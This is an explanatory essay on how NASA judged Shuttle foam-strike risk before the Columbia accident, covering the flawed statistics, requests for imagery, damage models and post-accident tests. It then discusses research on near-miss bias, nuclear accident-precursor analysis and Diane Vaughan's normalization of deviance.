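The Shuttle had come closer to disaster in December 1988, two months after flights resumed following the Challenger accident. About 85 seconds into the launch of STS-27R, debris hit the orbiter Atlantis. Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm, and the commander, "Hoot" Gibson, later said that Atlantis looked as if it had been "blasted by a shotgun". After landing, engineers counted 707 marks, 298 of them larger than an inch, and found one tile missing. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate over an antenna. Gibson told the board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.

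The debris probably came from a heat-resistant coating on the nose of the right booster, not from the tank. NASA closed the matter because it was about to use a better coating. The new coating was a reasonable response to this source of debris, but it left the tiles as fragile as before. NASA's investigators had also recommended looking for ways to eliminate debris sources or limit the damage, and noted that attention to tile damage varied with its severity.

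### Fixes, and flights that NASA did stop

After STS-7, NASA reduced the angle of the foam ramp from 45 degrees to between 22 and 30, based on wind-tunnel tests. When STS-87, launched in November 1997, came back with 109 marks larger than an inch, NASA classified the damage as "out-of-family". Engineers traced the extra shedding to a new gas used to make the machine-sprayed foam, which NASA had adopted to cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons. Over nine flights they thinned the foam on the worst-affected panels and added vent holes, and managers then declared the shedding acceptable.

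According to the board, this work only returned foam loss to its usual level, which had stayed roughly constant throughout the program. That is hard to reconcile with the lasting rise in debris strikes that Benjamin and colleagues date to 1998. The vent holes were also based on a doubtful theory, that gas trapped in small voids expanded and blew the foam off. Douglas Osheroff, a physicist on the board, tested this by gluing foam to a brass plate and pumping dyed liquid underneath. He expected the foam to burst, but the pressure opened a thin crack to the surface and escaped, which suggests that small voids alone wouldn't blow off a piece of the ramp.

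Foam was difficult to study because engineers had no proven way to inspect the inside of a finished ramp without cutting it open, and no ground test could reproduce all the stresses of a launch at once. NASA put tougher tiles on parts of the orbiters, but these conducted too much heat to cover the larger areas.

In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight of losing an orbiter through tile failure, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk. About 85% of the risk came from 15% of the tiled area, so NASA could have concentrated on protecting a few critical places. NASA praised the study, but the board concluded that it had not fully used the results. The study didn't cover the carbon panels.

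NASA was also willing to stop flying for other faults. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counts three times between the Challenger and Columbia accidents when technical problems grounded the fleet for a month or more. In the summer of 2002, four weeks before STS-107 was due to launch, maintenance on the orbiter Discovery uncovered problems that grounded every Shuttle. Managers could therefore resist schedule pressure when they believed a fault was dangerous, but most of them no longer believed that foam strikes were.

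### The case for launching STS-113

NASA flew these missions out of numerical order: STS-112 in October 2002, STS-113 in November and STS-107, Columbia's last flight, in January 2003. The foam lost on STS-112 hit a ring joining the tank to a booster and left a dent 3 inches deep. The group that analyzed launch pictures recommended recording the loss as an in-flight anomaly. Instead, managers under Ron Dittemore, who now ran the Shuttle program, gave the tank office an "action" to find the cause. An action didn't have to be complete before the next launch. They set a deadline that fell after STS-113, and it later slipped past STS-107.

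On October 31 Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying STS-113. His first slide stated that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue, and that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant loss from a bipod ramp. NASA had in fact recorded four, counting STS-112. His second slide listed the reasons to fly:

| Smelser's reason | Problem |
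|---|---|
| The ramp had not changed since STS-54 | False: NASA had altered its shape, starting with tank 76 |
| Foam had caused no "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, including three with known ramp losses | Only the flights with losses tested what a loss could do |
| Design, process and equipment had not changed over the last 60 tanks | False, because of the same alteration |
| Workers with over 20 years' experience had made the ramps | They had also made the ramp that failed on STS-112 |
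| The work used craftsmanship and validated methods | The same kind of work had produced ramps that shed foam |
| Inspection and handling had not changed | They had not prevented the earlier losses |
| The chance of losing ramp foam was no higher or lower than before | The next ramp was as likely to fail as earlier ones |
| The tank was safe to fly with no added risk | The existing risk was unknown |

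Most of these reasons amount to a claim that nothing had changed. But the ramp had just failed, so if nothing had changed, NASA should have expected it to keep failing at the same rate. "No added risk" has a similar weakness, because it compares the next flight with earlier ones and not with any standard of safety. If each earlier flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, so does a flight with no added risk.

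Bryan O'Connor, NASA's top safety official, questioned the reasoning, and those at the meeting agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". With the new label, NASA at least acknowledged a threat, but it made no change to the next two tanks and didn't update its analysis of the hazard.

Managers had reasons to avoid delaying STS-113. If it had slipped beyond early December, the crew it was due to bring home from the International Space Station would have exceeded their 180-day limit. NASA had also promised to launch a major section of the station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Senior officials denied that the date put undue pressure on the program, but many of their employees disagreed, and the board thought the evidence supported the employees.

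### The 99% estimate

The headquarters safety office presented a report with Smelser's slides. The report used the record of 61 flights to estimate a 99% chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The board called this calculation "sleight-of-hand".

The office had started its count just after STS-50, the last flight before STS-112 with a known loss, so it left out all three earlier known losses. It also treated the two ramps as equally likely to fail, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose foam. This may be how it got 99%, since one loss among 122 ramps is a success rate of 99.2%, while one loss in 61 flights is 98.4%. Finally, it counted flights without pictures of the ramp as flights without a loss.

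After the accident, the board had NASA search all its pictures. They showed the left ramp clearly enough to check on 72 of the 113 flights, and it had lost foam on seven of those 72, or 9.7%. Two of these losses, on STS-52 and STS-62, were among the safety office's 61 flights, but nobody had noticed them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been from about 5% to 19%. At the board's rate, there was an 18% chance that at least one of the next two flights would lose ramp foam, compared with 2% at the safety office's rate.

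Five of the seven foam losses happened on Columbia, and the board at first considered faulting NASA for missing a trend. It decided that the pattern probably arose because NASA had pictures of the ramp from a larger share of Columbia's missions (26 of 28, compared with 14 of 30 for Discovery).

### Which flights tested the hazard

Someone who wants to know whether a seat belt works should count crashes, not journeys. In the same way, a flight on which the ramp stayed intact provides no evidence about what happens when it comes off. The formula that gave an upper bound for clean flights gives very different answers depending on what counts as a trial:

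| What counts as a trial | Trials without disaster | 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight on Smelser's slide | 112 | 2.6% per flight |
| The ramp losses on his slide | 3 | 63% per loss |
| All the ramp losses now known before STS-107 | 6 | 39% per loss |

For six survived losses, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39, or 39%. If the ramp failed as often on the flights without usable pictures, three or four more losses probably went unseen. Ten survived losses would lower the bound to 26%, still far too high to be reassuring.

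If the flights were alike, the count of 112 flights means the risk from foam on a launch chosen at random was at most 2.6%, including the chance that no foam comes off. (The count was slightly too high, because STS-112 was only the 111th flight and Challenger's last mission never reached re-entry.) That limit was relevant to deciding whether to launch STS-113, although a risk that high is not negligible. After foam hit Columbia, managers needed to know the chance of disaster when foam does come off, and they had three or four known cases from which to judge it.

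After six survived foam losses, Laplace's rule gives a best guess of 1 in 8 for the chance that the next one causes disaster. Such losses occurred on about one flight in ten, so the risk per flight was a little over 1%, which is consistent with the long record of safe landings. A physical argument that foam was too light to break the wing could have justified a lower estimate, but nobody had tested it by firing foam at a carbon panel.

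The six losses also varied in how severely they tested the shuttle. The piece from STS-62 was only 3 inches long, and the piece from STS-112 hit a booster instead of the orbiter. The board's history includes no earlier case in which ramp foam is known to have struck a carbon panel, so no earlier flight was known to have tested whether a panel could survive such a strike.

### Requests for pictures of the wing

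Analysts spotted the strike on Columbia the day after launch. None of NASA's tracking cameras had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the Shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the ascent, and they wanted the military to photograph Columbia in orbit.

Managers received three requests. The first came from Bob Page, who led the picture analysts, and the second from a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most Shuttle operations. In the third, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-led the Debris Assessment Team, asked his superiors whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

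On January 22 Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said they didn't, and NASA canceled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she hadn't known the debris team wanted pictures, but she had never asked its members. No one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance needed to know what the military's cameras could show.

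The team then learned that it would have to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. Like Thiokol's engineers in 1986, its members had to prove that the vehicle was unsafe, but they wanted the pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but didn't send it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

### A damage model used far outside its range

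Without pictures, the team estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that engineers had fitted to impact tests. It gives the depth *p* to which debris penetrates a tile:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is its speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

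Engineers had checked the Crater formula against test pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test piece, and its assumed diameter of 6 inches was three times the largest for which the formula had been validated. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about applying it to this strike.

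The Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. The team discounted this result because the formula had overestimated damage in small-scale tests and did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. These were sensible reasons to expect less damage, but nobody had checked them with debris anywhere near the size of this foam.

For the carbon panels, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam would have hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it wouldn't penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Raising the limit for foam was reasonable, but the team relied on judgment to decide how much to raise it, and the increase was just large enough to cover the one dangerous case.

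The team may well have been right about the tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that when investigators later fired foam at a landing-gear door at shallow angles, it did little damage to the tiles. The fatal mistake concerned the carbon panels, which the team's briefings hardly discussed.

### How managers reasoned from earlier strikes

At the management team's meeting on January 21, Ham asked for the reasons NASA had given for flying after the foam losses on STS-87 and STS-112. She added that there wasn't much anyone could do during the flight about damage. Later that day she reread Smelser's slides and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review without objecting. The board concluded that Ham was mostly thinking about the next mission, which NASA would have to delay if it could no longer justify flying with foam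 loss.

Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, used earlier strikes to predict the damage. He wrote in an e-mail that pieces this large had hit an orbiter two or three times and had left a gouge 8 to 10 inches long and up to an inch deep. He expected nothing worse this time, but he acknowledged in the same e-mail that a big enough piece could cause a fatal burn-through at some 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside.

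Lambert Austin, who headed the integration office, was more cautious. Two days before managers settled the question, he answered "NO" when Ham asked whether foam was too light to endanger the orbiter. He explained that the program had never been able to rule out a catastrophe from debris, and he listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas.

On the night of January 23, a flight director told Columbia's commander and pilot by e-mail that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The next day the debris team presented its analysis to a crowded room. Its members stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and were using Crater far outside its range, but they concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarized this for the management team without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty,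 but the discussion soon turned to tile repairs. "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?" Ham asked. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

The managers could fairly say that no engineer had told them Columbia was unsafe. On January 26 Rocha accepted the last piece of analysis and wrote that it showed no safety issue. The next day a group of engineers agreed with the overall conclusion, though most of them still wanted pictures. But managers had asked only for the conclusion and had shown little interest in how uncertain it was.

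Ham's belief that nothing could be done was also wrong, or at least too pessimistic. NASA concluded after the accident that if pictures and a spacewalk had revealed the hole in the first week, technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready to launch by February 10. Columbia's crew had enough canisters to remove carbon dioxide from their air until February 15. The board considered a rescue challenging but feasible, though almost everything would have had to go right, and a second crew would have faced the same foam hazard.

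### Firing foam at a wing

After the accident, some people at NASA still doubted that foam could break a carbon panel. Investigators tested this by firing a 1.67-pound block of foam from a gas gun at panels from other orbiters. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the test on June 6, 2003, was the first to use real carbon panels instead of fiberglass ones. It left a crack 5.5 inches long. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Test supports theory that foam damaged shuttle* quotes Scott Hubbard, the board member in charge of the tests, as saying they had shown "for the first time" that foam at the speed of the accident could break such a panel. The crack alone probably wouldn't have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage.

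On July 7 investigators fired a foam block at panel 8, the most likely point of impact, at 777 feet per second. It punched a hole about 16 by 17 inches. Onlookers gasped, according to *Foam impact test blows hole in shuttle wing panel* (Harwood, 2003), and Warwick reported that the extent of the damage surprised the testers. The block carried about 15,700 foot-pounds of energy, about 2.6 million times what the designers had required the panels to withstand. The panels were far stronger than required, but nobody had known how much energy they could withstand.

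The July test could not reproduce the accident exactly. Investigators aimed the foam block at a point where the impact would load the panel heavily, and turned it so that a long edge hit squarely. In June they had used a different panel and had not turned the block, and the neighboring panels were fiberglass, which may have reduced the damage. Blocks of the same weight at nearly the same speed caused a probably survivable crack in June and a fatal hole in July. Because the damage depended so much on where and how the foam hit, six earlier foam losses of different sizes and on different paths were a poor guide to the seventh.

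## Why near misses are read as successes

In October 2002, foam from STS-112's tank dented a booster ring. Managers could have recorded the flight as a success, because the crew came home, or as a failure, because NASA's specification didn't allow the tank to shed foam. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first would lower an estimate of the risk and the second would raise it. The flight was a near miss, an event that did no serious harm but would have done so under slightly different conditions. Experiments suggest that most people treat near misses much as they treat successes.

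### How a near miss moves the estimate

Suppose hot gas sometimes damages a seal on a rocket. (The numbers here are invented.) Engineers think damage occurs on 1 flight in 20 and destroys the rocket 1 time in 4, so they put the chance of losing the next flight at 1 in 80, or 1.25%. They are about as confident in these estimates as if they had seen one damaged seal in 20 flights and one loss in four flights with damage. The next flight then returns safely with a damaged seal.

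An analyst who counts only losses adds a success to the record and lowers the estimated risk from 1 in 80 to 1 in 81. One who counts only damaged seals now has 2 in 21 instead of 1 in 20, which nearly doubles the estimated risk, to 2.4%. Each uses only half of the evidence, because the flight showed both that damage is more common than the engineers thought and that the rocket can survive it at least some of the time.

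| What happens on the next flight | Chance of damage | Chance that damage destroys the rocket | Chance of losing the following flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the flight) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 | 1.25% |
| No damage | 1 in 21 | 1 in 4 | 1.19% |
| Damage, but the rocket survives | 2 in 21 | 1 in 5 | 1.90% |
| Damage destroys the rocket | 2 in 21 | 2 in 5 | 3.81% |

The near miss raises the estimate by about half. If every later flight also came back damaged, the estimate would keep rising through the seventh near miss in a row, then fall slowly, returning to 1.25% only after the 56th.

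The result depends on what the engineers were unsure about. If a long record had already shown that damage occurs on half of all flights, another damaged seal would barely change that rate. The flight's safe return would lower the estimated chance that damage is fatal from 1 in 4 to 1 in 5, and the estimated overall risk from 12.5% to 10%. So people can be right to feel safer after a near miss. But the calculation also assumes that all damage is alike, which was not true of damage to O-rings or damage from foam.

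### Dillon and Tinsley's experiments

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, and significantly different ones after a failure. According to the summary of the work in *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought the manager more deserving of promotion after a near miss than after a failure, although the decisions were the same and only luck made the outcomes differ.

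In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Compared with those who had no information about earlier near misses, those who did felt the situation was less dangerous, were more confident of success, and were more likely to take the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants were learning from experience, as the engineers in the example did. They concluded that people felt safer after near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculated that the feeling of risk comes from association, while the estimate comes from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

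In a later account on PreventionWeb, Dillon's team attributes the effect to how dangerous people think an event would be, not how likely they think it is. This makes the behavior somewhat easier to defend, because surviving a hazard is some evidence about its consequences. A person could still give that evidence far too much weight, since one survival moved the engineers' estimate in the example only from 1 in 4 to 1 in 5.

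### Judging a decision by its result

The ratings of project managers show outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more favorably when it turns out well. The classic experiment, by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey in 1988, had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people recruited online, and registered their main hypotheses in advance.

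Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
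|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are larger than the 0.21 to 0.53 standard deviations in the original study. One likely reason is that Baron and Hershey showed each participant both endings, and some remembered their earlier rating. In the new experiment, each person saw only one ending.

Most participants didn't think it was a mistake to consider the outcome when evaluating the decision. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether it should count, the average answers were between 4.1 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. But participants had already rated the decision, so some may have been justifying their ratings. Even those who said outcomes should not count gave ratings that differed by 0.64 standard deviations depending on the outcome, although the 95% interval is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08.

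This is good evidence of outcome bias, but the experiment had no near-miss condition, so it doesn't replicate Dillon and Tinsley's main finding. Participants also knew the exact risk was 8%, so they could learn nothing more about it from a single result, whereas Shuttle managers didn't know their risk and could reasonably learn something from each landing. Pilots seem to have the same tendency. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons from close calls* (Dolan, 2019) reports a study that attributes the problem partly to outcome bias.

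### Disasters that almost happened

People do sometimes take near misses as warnings. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argued in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened notice that the system is vulnerable and take more precautions. In their account, people who instead see it as a disaster that did not occur conclude that the system is resilient, underestimate the danger and take fewer precautions.

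They found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. It held for groups with different levels of expertise, so experience with a hazard doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. An earlier paper, *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), reported experiments in which people who knew of past near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance.

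According to *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, people who hear about a "resilient" near miss take fewer precautions than people who hear about no near miss, while those who hear about a "vulnerable" one take about as many. If so, telling managers how close a flight came to disaster may only cancel the false reassurance and return them to their earlier level of caution, which may itself have been too low.

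Shuttle flights could fit either description. The commander of STS-27R, which lost a tile, saw that flight as a narrow escape. On STS-112, foam dented a booster that had finished its job by the time it separated, and that flight was easier to see as proof that the vehicle could withstand a strike. But the foam could have hit the orbiter instead, and the dent didn't show what would have happened then.

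### Evidence from outside these experiments

Dillon, Tinsley and their colleagues ran most of the experiments on near misses, so evidence from other researchers matters. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* describes two experiments, with 51 and 104 participants, in which people bet on a wheel of fortune. When the wheel stopped close to a large penalty, they rated themselves luckier, although they had neither won nor lost anything. This fits the idea that a narrow escape feels like good news, but feeling lucky isn't the same as thinking a hazard is less dangerous.

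*Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, published in August 2026, describes an earlier study of how residents responded to aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. People who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to expect that later shocks would do them little harm too.

By contrast, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reports an association between near misses and higher perceived risk among agricultural students in Ireland. About a quarter of the sample, 106 students, reported a near miss on a farm in the past year, and between 78% and 91% of them, depending on the hazard, had a higher perception of risk. The association was statistically significant, but the survey can't show that the near misses caused the concern, since students who worry more may notice more close calls. The survey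 would also have missed students who had narrow escapes and thought nothing of them, because students reported only the events they recognized as near misses. The result is therefore compatible with Tinsley and colleagues' distinction.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, working with Dillon and Tinsley, looked for the same effect in US airline records. According to Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, the study found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

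Madsen also found, according to Design World, that NASA cataloged near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders promoted a climate of safety and emphasized the importance of its projects. Columbia's last launch came during a period of low reporting. These are correlations, and a recent accident, for example, could both lead leaders to talk more about safety and increase reporting. But the finding means that a small number of reported anomalies in 2002 would have been poor evidence that few had occurred.

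### From a partial failure to a probability of disaster

Nuclear regulators have a method for rating events by how likely a disaster was, given what had already gone wrong, rather than as successes or failures. In the *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the operating experience of American reactors and rank events by this probability. An accident precursor is an event that completes part of a path to an accident.

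The calculation starts from a probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of model that NASA adopted after Challenger. For reactors, the disaster in question is usually damage to the core. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes two versions of the calculation:

- If equipment was broken or degraded for a time but nothing called on it, the analyst sets its probability of failure to 1, or to some intermediate value if it still partly worked. Everything else in the model stays the same. The analyst then recalculates the probability of core damage over that period and subtracts the normal figure for a period of the same length.
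- If something that could start an accident actually happened, such as a small leak of coolant, the analyst sets the probability of that event to 1 and of all other starting events to 0. The analyst also adjusts for any equipment that was out of order at the time. The model then gives the conditional probability of core damage directly.

The result is an estimate of how much protection was left. The NRC counts a degraded condition as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. In one of its 2024 cases, a gasket failed on an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, and lubricating oil leaked. The NRC lists the condition as lasting 195 days.

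Suppose, using invented figures rather than FitzPatrick's, that a plant normally has a 10 in a million chance of core damage per year and that losing one generator doubles it. Over 195 days, the probability is 5.3 in a million normally and 10.7 in a million without the generator. The increase of about 5.3 in a million is more than five times the threshold. The absence of an accident during those 195 days does not change this result.

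Near misses give regulators far more to learn from than accidents do. *The fair reward problem* (2019) notes that the nuclear industry has had few real accidents but hundreds of serious precursors, and that a precursor counts as a closer miss when it had a higher conditional probability of leading to an accident. It also points out that regulators could give more weight to how severe an accident would be, because core damage at one site may do much more harm than at another.

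The method inherits any gaps in the model, though. A model that left out foam from the tank making a hole in the wing would have put the conditional probability of losing the Shuttle after a foam strike at zero.

NASA adapted the approach in its *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook*, published in December 2011, five months after the last Shuttle landed. Analysts review anomalies for what they imply about the safety of the whole system, and use both calculation and discussion to work out what the same anomalies could do in other circumstances. They look for those that could have worse consequences next time if nobody corrects the cause. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, by Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, describes this as a bridge between risk models, which often rely on historical or generic failure rates, and anomalies, which show how a particular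 system is actually failing. Applying the process to foam would have meant asking what a piece that hit a booster could have done to a wing.

### Getting people to report near misses

An organization can learn from a near miss only if someone reports it. *The fair reward problem* warns that if nobody is penalized for severe precursors that ended well only by luck, an organization grows overconfident and manages risk worse. But Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that when organizations use the same reports to discipline people and to find hazards, they give people a reason to keep quiet.

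Aviation has dealt with this by offering pilots limited protection. NASA manages the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports of incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still penalize a pilot who reports a possible violation, but it can't suspend their certificate. The system doesn't accept reports of accidents or deliberate violations. Tamuz cautions that because reporting is voluntary, a rise or fall in the number of reports isn't a reliable sign of a change in safety.

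Even when analysts read a near miss correctly, accidents can still follow. The system's staff noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

### When surviving damage is evidence of margin

Engineers often assume that parts of a system will fail and design for it. If a twin-engine airliner loses one engine and lands safely on the other, the backup has worked as intended. The airline should find out why the engine failed, but it can be a little more confident that the aircraft flies on one engine. Surviving a failure can also be reassuring when engineers already know how often the fault occurs and the next case will be no more severe.

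Stopping for every anomaly would also be unworkable. Orbiters routinely came home with marks in their tiles, so a program that stopped for each one could not have kept flying. Attempted fixes can make things worse, as when crews raised the pressure of the O-ring leak check and blew more holes in the putty. Investigations also take experts away from work on other hazards. This is why the NRC has a threshold and the aviation system's analysts sort reports by importance before studying any in depth.

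The reason the damage stopped where it did matters most. The laboratory tests on cut O-rings were evidence of a safety margin for rings damaged in that way, but nobody knew how deep the erosion would be on the next flight. The crew of STS-27R may have survived only because the missing tile happened to cover an aluminum plate.

If engineers can't explain why a system survived, they can sometimes test it under worse conditions. Investigators did this in 2003, when they fired foam at wing panels after the loss of Columbia. NASA could have run the same kind of test in 1983, after STS-7 lost foam from the same ramp that Columbia later did.

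## Normalization of deviance as an explanation

Experiments on near misses mostly test people one at a time, but NASA made its decisions to keep flying in formal reviews, where dozens of engineers and managers had the job of finding one another's mistakes. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued in 2015 with a new preface about Columbia), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, gives the best-known explanation of why these reviews failed. In her account, people at NASA gradually came to treat departures from the design's predictions as normal, through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable. She called this process the normalization of deviance.

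### From misconduct to mistake

After the Challenger accident, the accepted story was that NASA's managers had known the launch was dangerous and had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model, because it assumes that managers break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose by it. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls picking Challenger as an example of such misconduct. Thirteen months into the project, she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the procedures.

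At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception, but the commission's members had taken "waive" to mean "ignore". Feynman was also astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, the only charts the commission had looked at. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the Shuttle, and a 1981 NASA document explaining them. Because the Shuttle was experimental, some risk would remain after every precaution, and engineers had to decide before each flight whether to accept it.

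Vaughan drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, so her account of what people believed is unusually well supported. Her claim that the people involved broke no rules is probably too strong. Marshall left the first case of O-ring erosion out of its problem-tracking system, although it entered other anomalies. Vaughan also describes a launch constraint as a requirement for extra review, which is how Mulloy treated it, but under Marshall's own rules it barred launching. Managers could complete the paperwork for such a rule without fulfilling its purpose.

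### How each flight reset the standard

In the history of the booster joints, Vaughan found the same five steps again and again:

1. Engineers find damage that the design did not predict, which is a signal of possible danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledges the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepts the damage as a tolerable risk.
5. The Shuttle flies.

Each time the Shuttle came back safely, the damage NASA had accepted became a precedent. Engineers then compared the next case of damage with that precedent instead of with the original design, which had allowed no erosion. If engineers accepted damage 20% deeper than the previous maximum each time, to take an invented figure, no single increase would look large, but after ten increases they would be accepting damage about six times as deep as at the start.

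Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls the first acceptance of an imperfection the critical one. A manager told her that after it, "You can't go back." Robert Hotz, a member of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, suggested to Mulloy that NASA's criteria for flying had risen as it gained experience with erosion. Mulloy agreed that they had in the case where a primary ring never sealed.

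The engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had recommended earlier flights in their own analyses. Most of those flights had no booster damage, and when damage appeared, engineers usually found a local cause, such as a piece of lint on an O-ring, and corrected it. In *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, an interview with Retro Report, Vaughan said that even the worst erosion had not made a joint fail, so engineers worked on a new design without rushing.

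### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan argues that the cycle continued for years because of what she calls the culture of production, a set of beliefs about what normal work looked like. The Apollo program had left NASA with a demand for rigorous, quantitative argument. Congress had approved the Shuttle as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, so engineers and managers also had to watch costs and keep to the schedule. As NASA relied more on contractors, engineers and managers had to follow more procedures.

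Together, these demands made it harder to act on doubts about the joint. As long as engineers had numbers suggesting that it would hold, they couldn't interrupt the schedule to find out why it was behaving as it did. If they had only a hunch that something was wrong, they couldn't use it at a launch review. Following every procedure also reassured them that they had done all they could for safety. In this account, schedule pressure mattered a great deal, but it worked by influencing what engineers and managers considered reasonable, so they could trade safety for time without consciously deciding to.

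A manager on the booster project told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time each day on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, but with the joints, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings".

Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy to explain why outsiders didn't notice the pattern. She means that the structure of a large organization can hide a problem even when nobody is trying to hide it. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, this material was down to two pages and ten minutes. The Shuttle had about 60 million parts, so senior reviewers depended on the people who worked on each part to tell them which problems were serious. A House committee that also investigated the accident concluded that these reviews couldn't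 be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that the project's own managers had already accepted.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had also criticized a management structure that let safety problems "bypass key Shuttle managers", but it put more blame on the managers who failed to pass them on. Vaughan's explanation works better for the early years than for the last few months before the accident. After the August 1985 briefing, the management structure no longer kept headquarters from knowing about the damage, but headquarters still accepted Thiokol and Marshall's judgment that it was safe to fly.

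### Russian roulette

Feynman described the same history more harshly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident quoted him as calling NASA's decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". He said that when the Shuttle flew with eroded O-rings and nothing happened, people suggested that the risk was lower for the next flight and relaxed their standards a little "because we got away with it last time". The commission adopted this as one of its findings.

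The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the launches can be compared to Russian roulette only in hindsight. Players know they might be about to die, but NASA's staff did not think they were taking that kind of risk. They assessed the launches one at a time, and each time they went through the review process and concluded that it was safe to fly. Vaughan also rejects the comparison, because engineers had relied on analysis of the damage as well as on the safe flights.

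There is good evidence that the managers were not knowingly gambling. Vaughan points out that Challenger could have launched that afternoon instead, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. This was still below Thiokol's limit of 53°F, but managers who thought the morning launch was dangerous could have reduced the danger by waiting a few hours. NASA also allowed no outside communication with crews during their first 48 hours in orbit, which contradicts the rumor that it had to launch so that President Reagan could speak to the crew during that evening's State of the Union address. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more O-ring damage, but not a catastrophe.

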